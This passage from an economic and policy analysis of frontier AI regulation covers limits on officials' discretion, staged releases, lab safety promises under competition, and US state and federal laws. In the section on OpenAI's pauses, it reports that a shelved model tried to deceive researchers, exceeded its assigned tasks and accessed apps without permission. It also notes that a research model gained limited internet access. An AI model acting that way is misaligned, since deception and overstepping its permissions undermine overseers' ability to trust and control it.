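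If outsiders could verify the need for an exception, a rule could allow it. When they can't, an exception for emergencies gives a tempted official a reason to declare an emergency. A ceiling avoids this because officials can act freely below it without explaining themselves, and no explanation lets them exceed it. But it also stops them when exceeding it would be right.

An invented example shows how the best ceiling depends on how strongly officials are tempted to admit too many organisations. Suppose the right number to admit to a risky new model in its first month is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and officials learn it from classified tests. Under pressure from customers, they admit b too many if nobody limits them. Society's loss is the square of the error. Congress should set the ceiling where the cases in which it is too low balance those in which it is too high. If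 b is below 50, that ceiling is 100 − b, and the average loss is b² − b³/75.

| Excess b | Loss if officials are free | Loss if the number is always 50 | Best ceiling | Loss under that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 833 | 90 | 87 |
| 30 | 900 | 833 | 70 | 540 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 833 | 50 | 833 |

When the temptation is slight, officials do far better than a fixed number, and the ceiling hardly matters. When the temptation is 30, officials without a ceiling do worse than a crude rule, but officials with a ceiling of 70 do better than both. When it is 50, officials always go up to the ceiling, so they have no real discretion.

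Officials' private information matters as much. If published evidence showed that the right number lay between 40 and 60, an excess of only 10 would make a fixed 50 the best policy. Athey and colleagues similarly conclude that a central bank should have less freedom as the temptation grows relative to its private information. The case for discretion over frontier models is therefore strongest just after a new capability appears, when classified tests reveal something the public cannot know, and it weakens as outside researchers catch up.

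The same calculation applies to favouritism. Suppose officials give 30 too many organisations access to the model of a company they like and 30 too few access to the model of one they dislike. A ceiling of 70 organisations and a floor of 30 cut the average loss from 900 to 540 for both companies. But all these results assume that someone other than the officials sets and enforces the limits. If officials could move the ceiling whenever it constrained them, the losses would be those in the second column of the table.

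A ceiling can be disastrous in a real emergency, so Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, adds an override. The government appoints a strict central banker, as Rogoff proposed, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty exceeds anything the government would gain, so the banker sets policy alone. In a severe shock the gain would exceed the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough that the government has no reason to step in.

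McCallum objected to delegation because governments take their power back when the stakes are high. In Lohmann's design that is useful, as long as governments are deterred from doing it otherwise. The deterrent is largely publicity, such as a vote in Congress or a statement that reporters can question. A government that can overrule its regulator by private letter faces almost no deterrent, so it will do so in ordinary times too.

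### Limited trials and moving limits

Among economists who have modelled the release of AI systems directly, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) come closest to defending case-by-case approval, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer has built a system whose harm to outsiders is not yet known, and the developer is more optimistic about it than society is. The developer can sell the system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first, which may reveal how harmful it is. After the first period, the developer can still withdraw the system.

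Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full release is worth 100 in each of two periods. Society puts the chance that the system does harm of 300 per period at 50%, while the developer puts it at 10%. A trial with 5% of users would show whether the system is harmful. If the developer releases to everyone at once, society expects to lose 50 in the first period and gain 50 in the second, because by then it can withdraw a harmful system, so the total is zero. If the developer runs the trial first, society expects to lose 2.5 in the first period and gain 50 in the second, for a total of 47.5.

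Making the developer pay for harm would not lead it to run the trial. It expects to pay 30 where society expects harm of 150, so it releases to everyone at once. A tax in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, and it would understate its optimism to pay less. A regulator that limits the first release to 5% of users, and then approves or withdraws the system, gets the best result without knowing what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this policy with a tax at a fixed rate per user, and note that a more elaborate tax, which confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, would work as well as the limit.

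They also show that the limit still works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Liability is even weaker in that case, because the developer ignores any damages beyond what it could pay.

A regulator in this model makes no promises. It sees the results of the trial and then does whatever is best. This avoids time inconsistency only because the model assumes that the regulator wants exactly what society wants and that the developer cannot spend money to make the system safer. Once safeguards are possible, time inconsistency returns. In the earlier example of a threat to block a careless model, a trial that confirmed the figures would lead this regulator to approve the model, so the developer would still skip the safeguards.

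A trial is also useful only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Under the model, the best policy for an irreversible release, such as published weights, is to compare the expected benefit with the expected harm and decide once.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models the development of a technology through irreversible steps. The regulator does not know what the developer is learning about the technology, or how fast, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case. That policy limits how far the developer may take the technology, with no tax or penalty below the limit. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own evidence changes.

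The developer needs no pressure to stop below the limit because it is more willing to take risks than society is. If it learns something that makes it want to stop, society would want to stop too. A tax would make the developer stop for reasons unrelated to danger.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each step in scaling up a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster. If no disaster occurs, the developer's confidence that the technology is safe rises to 56% after one step, 75% after five and 90% after ten. A developer willing to proceed at 50% confidence would take all ten steps. A society that wanted 90% confidence would agree to scaling up only after the tenth, by which point a dangerous technology would have had an 89% chance of causing a disaster. A record without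 disasters also offers little reassurance if it consists of near misses that nobody noticed.

The pace of development matters as well as its extent. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a case where people also learn about a technology as time passes, even if nobody scales it up. The best policy then becomes a cap on how much a developer can scale up in each period, which again moves with the evidence. Waiting can also give others time to prepare defences, which was the US government's main reason for wanting a few weeks' delay in June 2026.

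Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only this moving limit needs no commitment. Under the others, the regulator may later want to revise the policy. For example, a developer might stall in the hope of easier terms, or the regulator might stop worrying about a possibility that had justified the original policy. Under the moving limit, a developer that stops early has shown the regulator that stopping is right, so it gains nothing by stalling.

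The proof covers how fast a developer goes, but not how much it spends on safety. In the main model a technology is safe or harmful from the start, and in an extension it may become safer with time, but the developer cannot pay to make it safer. The proof also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants at every date, so it does not cover an official who faces an election or favours a particular company.

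| Work | Policy | Must anyone keep a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Athey and colleagues; Amador and colleagues | A ceiling, with freedom below it | Yes: whoever sets the ceiling must hold to it |
| Lohmann | A strict official whom the government can overrule at a cost | Yes: the government must be unable to avoid the cost |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | No, if the regulator shares society's aims |
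| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A limit that moves with the regulator's evidence | No, on the same condition |

### Start with principles, prepare, or wait

Policy writers reach similar conclusions without the mathematics. Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning with principles and moving towards rules, based on seven assumptions. They assume that developers can handle uncertainty, that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, yet can judge a company's plan better than they could write one.

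Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5's safeguard in June 2026 fits the assumption about developers. But regulators with limited expertise will also struggle to judge a plan, because most of the evidence comes from the company. Schuett and colleagues therefore pair the principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and with an urgent effort to build the regulator's skills. A government that adopted only the principles would leave companies to assess themselves.

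They also recommend deciding separately for each requirement how specific to be, and work through nine safety practices, from testing models to protecting weights. A deadline for reporting an incident can be a precise rule today because it hardly depends on what models can do. The safeguards needed against hacking change every few months, so a principle suits them better.

Other writers would wait before imposing any requirements. Winter and Bullock argue that governments predict technology badly and then find their laws hard to change. In 1992, the US Congress passed an act on home taping that personal computers soon made almost irrelevant, whereas its hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so it is unlikely to fix a mistaken AI law quickly.

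Their essay recommends "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, help companies secure their model weights and collect information. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also favour requirements that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Such a requirement is fully a rule, because developers can know in advance what would trigger it and what would follow.

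The essay came out in April 2026, and events that June supported part of its argument. Winter and Bullock had written that a better-informed government would need to be less heavy-handed in an emergency, and the shutdown of Fable 5 was a heavy-handed response by a government that had no suitable power ready. They had also pointed out that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal.

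However, they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They accept that some catastrophes require quick executive action, but they worried that a government might use such powers against its opponents. They cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries. One of the most developed arguments for flexible AI policy therefore does not extend to the kind of power that officials used that June.

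The proposal has critics on both sides. People who think the danger is already clear want strict rules now, and Winter and Bullock answer that their measures are better than nothing. Libertarians fear that an agency with new powers will use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot rule this out, and they rely on Congress and the White House to restrain an overzealous agency, which would help little if the overzealous official worked in the White House. After Bullock (2026) published a shorter version in July, one reader commented that *Trump v. Slaughter* had made it much harder to build the expert staff the plan needs. Another thought the hardest part would be deciding when to use the new powers.

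Waiting has a drawback that its supporters tend to understate. When Congress does not legislate, officials still act if something alarms them, using whatever powers they can find. Developers then get neither a rule nor the carefully prepared discretion that Winter and Bullock have in mind.

### Secrecy, surprise and decisions that vary by firm

Nearly all these arguments are for letting the content of requirements change. Officials can still publish a principle, a ceiling, a trigger or a threshold that lasts three months. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, which rejects the hope of writing lasting AI rules, proposes modular rules with several triggers, and a regulator could publish those too. Publication is especially important to Koh and Sanguanmoo's result. If a developer had to guess where the limit was, it might stop for fear of crossing it, and the regulator could no longer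 infer anything about danger from its decision to stop.

Only security can justify secrecy, and some of the security arguments are strong. A developer that knows the threshold is 60 can train its model to score 58 while leaving its real abilities intact. The government's choice of threshold may also draw on classified knowledge of which hospitals, banks or power stations are easiest to attack. If the government announced that it would hold back any model able to defeat a particular control system, attackers would learn where to look. These are reasons to keep a test's contents secret, and in some cases the passing score. They are not reasons to hide who decides, how long a delay can last or how a developer can challenge a refusal, because attackers learn nothing useful from these.

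There is also theory on how to limit discretion when the future is hard to predict. Amador and colleagues' ceiling is best when the person setting it knows how likely each situation is. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that someone who does not know this, and wants protection against the worst case, does better with a ceiling drawn at random than with any fixed one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) arrives at a related scheme, in which one default decision is always available and an official who wants more freedom enters a lottery for it.

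A regulator could apply the same idea to developers by publishing a range of passing scores and drawing one by lot after each model is finished. In the earlier example, uncertainty about a requirement that averaged 50 with a spread of 20 raised the developer's safety spending from 50 to 73.5. A public lottery would have the same effect, and no one's opinion of the company could influence the draw. But it would also fail about one careful developer in eight, which is a serious drawback. The regulator must also commit to the lottery, because officials who can draw again when they dislike the result have full discretion.

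An emergency can justify acting before publishing anything, as in June 2026, but fast-moving technology does not justify withholding the criteria for months afterwards.

Decisions that vary by firm need a different defence, and the models provide little support for them. Guerreiro and colleagues' best policy sets the same limit for every developer, however optimistic, so the regulator does not need to know what each one believes. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the limit should change only when the regulator's beliefs about the technology change.

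Officials are right to treat two companies with identical models differently if one vets its customers and guards its weights while the other does neither, because these precautions affect safety. The careless company could earn the same treatment by taking the same precautions, so this kind of flexibility rewards safety spending.

A company's record is harder to handle. Officials who go easier on firms that report their own mistakes give every firm a reason to report them, and they have good grounds to look harder at a firm that has hidden one. But the line between cooperation and obedience can be unclear. An official might read Anthropic's decision not to pause Fable 5 on request as evidence that the company takes danger too lightly, or might resent it, and outsiders might not be able to tell which from the resulting letter.

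Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under supervision and often with some rules relaxed, already give supervisors this kind of choice. They spread from British financial regulation in 2015, and by 2023 there were about 100. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Supervisors typically have discretion over vetting and how many firms to admit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, wants published selection criteria and short waivers so that admission does not become a "regulatory privilege".

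The evidence suggests this worry is reasonable. After a decade of such schemes, Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) found little data on whether they are good policy. The available data indicates that participating firms benefit, but does not show whether anyone else does.

Choosing the users raises the same problem as choosing the firms. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model the households are identical, so it doesn't matter which 5% of them join the trial. But the 20 or so organisations that received GPT-5.6 in June 2026 could start repairing their systems, or getting ahead of their competitors, two weeks before everyone else, so the choice of organisations mattered a great deal.

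## Why AI firms' own safety promises weaken under competition

A developer might spend too little on safety even if the government kept every promise it made. Safety work uses staff, computing power and time, and a rival that skips it can reach customers first. If competition is the main reason developers underinvest in safety, making officials more predictable would help only a little.

Competition also gives firms a commitment problem of their own. A developer can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model while the danger is years away and the promise requires no sacrifice. Once the model exists and a competitor is about to launch, keeping the promise means losing customers and perhaps the lead. A regulator tempted to relax its standards faces the same time inconsistency.

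### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In the 2024 version, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the old policy included a commitment to pause.

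Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting it to build the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters are part of a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. It explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had called the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

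Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that developers protect their model weights even against the best-resourced attackers once AI can do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic itself plans at that point to complete ambitious security research projects, which is a much easier promise to keep.

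Some promises now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
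| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Nothing in the table applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A conditional promise is easier to believe than the old one because the company gives up less by keeping it, but Anthropic has to know what its rivals are doing to apply it, and it expects that it often won't.

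Anthropic published the rewrite more than three months before the government shut down Fable 5, so case-by-case control of releases cannot have caused the rewrite. The government did contribute, however, by not passing common rules that would also have bound Anthropic's competitors.

Competition doesn't explain every revision. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that the danger at that safety level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees added little. That may be right, but the company still narrowed a promise just when it had to start keeping it. In April 2026 it tightened its policy by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, the power to approve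 the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed commitments from any lab. This loss of trust also hurts other developers, who gain less from making promises when fewer people believe them.

### OpenAI's exception, its pauses and a shelved model

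In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

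These conditions work like the penalty in Lohmann's model, which a government incurs when it overrules its central banker. A company that has to announce it is lowering its standards will think harder before lowering them. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

In 2026 OpenAI made real sacrifices for safety several times. Its August pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be "Critical", was close to what its safety framework required. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework on the same day.

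OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

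The shelved model is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. Customers don't want software that lies to them and opens applications without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, with major gains in science and coding, according to Axios. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without an upgrade for some weeks while it had a strong product on sale.

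The pauses are better evidence, because a company loses research time during a pause whether or not customers notice. Monitoring also used scarce computing power that OpenAI could have sold. In September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

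None of these decisions tested the hardest case, in which a competitor is ahead and still accelerating. OpenAI's leaders apparently doubt that they could hold back in that case. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) found that AI executives and researchers were increasingly convinced they could not safely slow down alone.

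### Why restraint is hard to promise in a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that have left the race.

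They find that with more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on the danger reverses at that critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that extra resources can make a race with few firms safer because the firms spend some of them on safety.

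An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how the incentives work. Each of N firms puts a share s of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 100. Each firm then does best by choosing

s = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

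| Firms | Share of resources for speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 9 by racing but keeps racing because dropping out would be worse. A firm that dropped out would still face the 25% risk created by the other three, with no chance of winning, so it would expect to lose 25.

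Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly promising to go slowly, because its competitors slow down in response. The same is true in the two-firm version of the example, which also shows why such a promise is hard to believe.

| Situation | A's speed | B's speed | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm promises anything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
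| A promises 10% and keeps its word | 10% | 15% | 13% | 22 | 38 |
| A makes the promise, B slows down, and A breaks it | 18% | 15% | 17% | 27 | 22 |
| A rule holds both firms to 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35 | 35 |

If A can bind itself to slowing down, it gains slightly and B gains a lot. But once B has slowed down too, A does better by speeding up again, and B knows this in advance. So B ignores the promise, A doesn't make it, and each ends up with a payoff of 20.

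The result in this example depends on firms believing that a disaster would hurt them too. If neither did, each would put a third of its resources into speed, and A would cut its own payoff from 33 to 27 by keeping its promise. A lab run by people who dismiss the danger has no selfish reason to promise first, and a worried competitor's promise would help it win. The example also leaves out any harm from delay, although slower development postpones new medicines and other benefits.

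### When firms gain from a rule that binds them

A rule holding both firms to 10% would raise each one's payoff from 20 to 35. Either firm could get 38 if it alone broke the rule, so someone has to enforce it. Firms in this position may lobby for regulation out of self-interest, because the rule lets them keep a promise they would like to make. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita draws this conclusion about AI leaders who call for regulation while spending billions on development.

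Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a related result for two firms that work together. A general developer builds a model and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals. They share the revenue, which rises as the final product gets safer, but each pays for its own safety work.

To adapt their model with simple numbers, suppose each firm earns 1 for every unit of final safety, and adding x units costs x²/100. Without regulation, each firm adds 50 units, so final safety is 100 and each earns 75. Now suppose a regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for final safety of at least 90. The developer can stop investing, since the specialist has to reach 90 anyway. This weak rule lowers safety from 100 to 90, raises the developer's profit to 90 and cuts the specialist's to 9.

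If the regulator instead requires 100 units from the developer and 200 in the final product, each firm adds 100. Safety doubles, and each firm earns 100. Neither would have invested that much alone, because each pays the full cost of its work and receives only half of the revenue. Under the rule, each firm can count on the other to do its share.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum standard for either the developer or the specialists increases safety, with no backfiring effect. Its model has several competing specialists and a different cost of safety. Very strict standards can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the developer out. Regulators should therefore not assume that a weak rule on one party will backfire, but they have reason to check who can cut spending in response.

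In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders asked for something like the rule on both firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits they would not cross until they understood their models better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. OpenAI started by publishing its own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Labs would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

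Eight days later the company developed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold before continuing. Neither proposal specifies the first threshold, so neither yet binds anyone, including OpenAI. Earlier in the autumn, Altman had said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the exception in OpenAI's own framework.

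Scepticism about firms' motives is reasonable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. A large developer may also want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Firms give better evidence that they want to be bound when they support a specific limit, with penalties, that would have stopped one of their own models.

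### Customers, courts, insurers and staff

Competition can also increase safety. In Tsoy's model, businesses that build on an AI model bear the cost of its mistakes. For example, a travel agency loses customers if its chatbot misstates the cancellation terms. Competition among such businesses generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the developer may invest too little, because the businesses it supplies do not pay it for the full benefit of a safer model.

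Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition lowers safety, while Tsoy finds that it raises safety among the businesses using the model. The findings differ because they concern harm to different people. Tsoy covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't give them bad advice, but the people a bank robber harms with a model's help aren't the AI company's customers. Market pressure therefore does most to strengthen safeguards against errors and deception, and least to strengthen the filters that block dangerous requests.

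Liability would make developers take harm to outsiders into account. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, it stops working when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, so it is weakest for the largest dangers. Insurers could charge higher premiums to developers with poor safeguards, so that carelessness costs them money before any harm occurs. But insurers need records of past losses to set those premiums, and no such records exist for catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

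Staff may have more influence because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and stayed. Siddiqui reported that resignations and warnings from former researchers came before Altman told staff he was considering a pause coordinated with rival labs. Anthropic has promised to let employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

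Resignations can also make a lab less cautious over time, because the people most worried about safety leave and those who remain find it easier to continue. A researcher who quits over the race between labs can slow it only if they are hard to replace or the public notices.

### What case-by-case control adds to the race

Officials who can stop any release could impose the restraint that labs cannot promise each other. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, so neither gained much of a lead. Officials could also let labs pause together without fear of competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

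By keeping its framework from smaller labs, the government may have made it harder for them to join the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a race with fewer firms is safer. They suggest that a cautious public project could bring a similar benefit more directly by entering the race and encouraging private firms to slow down.

Limits help a firm only if it knows its rivals face them too. Anthropic's conditional promises require strong evidence about competitors, and the government's private letters provide none. The commitments that ended the Fable 5 shutdown bound Anthropic alone, and OpenAI's list of approved partners was secret. The government also reviews models around their release, but labs race during training, when a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research without asking anyone's permission.

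The administration has also said it does not want a slower race. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China would not. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models this rivalry between states as a race in which each side tries to move first, whereas standard investment theory predicts that uncertainty would make them wait. If Bessent's view prevails, labs cannot expect officials to hold them all back together, however much power those officials have over individual releases.

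What officials reward matters more when firms compete. Suppose a lab gains 40 by reaching the market first and loses 40 by arriving second, so the order of approval is worth 80 to it. If officials approve the safer model first, each lab has an incentive worth up to 80 to spend on safety, and competition makes models safer. If they first approve the lab they like better, each lab has the same incentive to spend on winning favour, and it can profit as much from its rival's delay as from its own approval. The earlier example, in which favour drew spending away from safety, involved only one company. Competition makes the loss larger, because a lab that spends on safeguards while its rival spends on access may have a safer model and still reach the market second.

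## Laws and bills that limit discretion without removing it

A law can specify who judges a frontier model, on what evidence and for how long, and still leave the judgement to officials. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that do part of this. In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act competes with a draft that Anthropic has circulated. These laws and proposals all leave somebody with discretion, and they differ mostly over who.

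### Three states that let developers set the standard

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53, its replacement, as "very light-touch". SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the main duties are to publish a safety framework and a report on each model, report critical safety incidents, and respect whistleblower protections.

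The statute fixes what a developer must publish, but the developer decides what level of ability counts as dangerous and what to do about it. The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if it does not. The maximum fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer in the top group.

Critics of fixed duties expect them to turn into box-ticking, and SB 53 is open to that criticism. A company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. The law also punishes developers for falling short of ambitious promises but not for making modest ones, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. No public evidence connects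 Anthropic's change to SB 53, and the company gave other reasons for it.

New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

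RAISE still differs from SB 53 in two useful ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so New York can tighten its requirements without passing another statute. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will enforce some provisions itself. But the head of the department serves at the governor's pleasure, whereas voters elect the attorneys general who enforce the laws in all three states.

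Illinois added a requirement for independent audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an auditor every year. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The audits check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass every year.

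CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, reports that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This is because a statute that copies what companies already do is easy to pass and keep, and it adds little to what a careful company would have spent anyway. It mainly affects companies that would otherwise have quietly let their standards slip.

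### The FRONTIER Act: rules, verifiers and a benefit test

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Besides frontier models, it covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). After the Fable 5 shutdown, LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far to handle such risks openly and lawfully. But LawAI opposed passing it as written, and wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925.

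The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would impose duties similar to those in state laws and let federal officials make them stricter. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, after public comment, and would review them at least once a year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". To guard against box-ticking, the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it.

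The definition of good enough is a standard in Kaplow's sense, under which the verifier judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This brings back the problem of the empty threat. In the earlier invented example, the model built without safeguards was still worth more than the harm it was expected to do, so a verifier who applied the definition literally would pass it and the developer would skip the safeguards. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution that reduces harm by more than it costs. The Under Secretary could move towards that test through the minimum requirements, but the definition would stay in the statute.

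The bill schedules updates, the usual answer to the complaint that statutes become outdated. Changes to the coverage thresholds take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations, so the rules would not change for a developer that had already spent its money. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, even though the bill directs officials to consider more efficient algorithms, which call for a lower threshold. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations.

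### Who checks the auditors?

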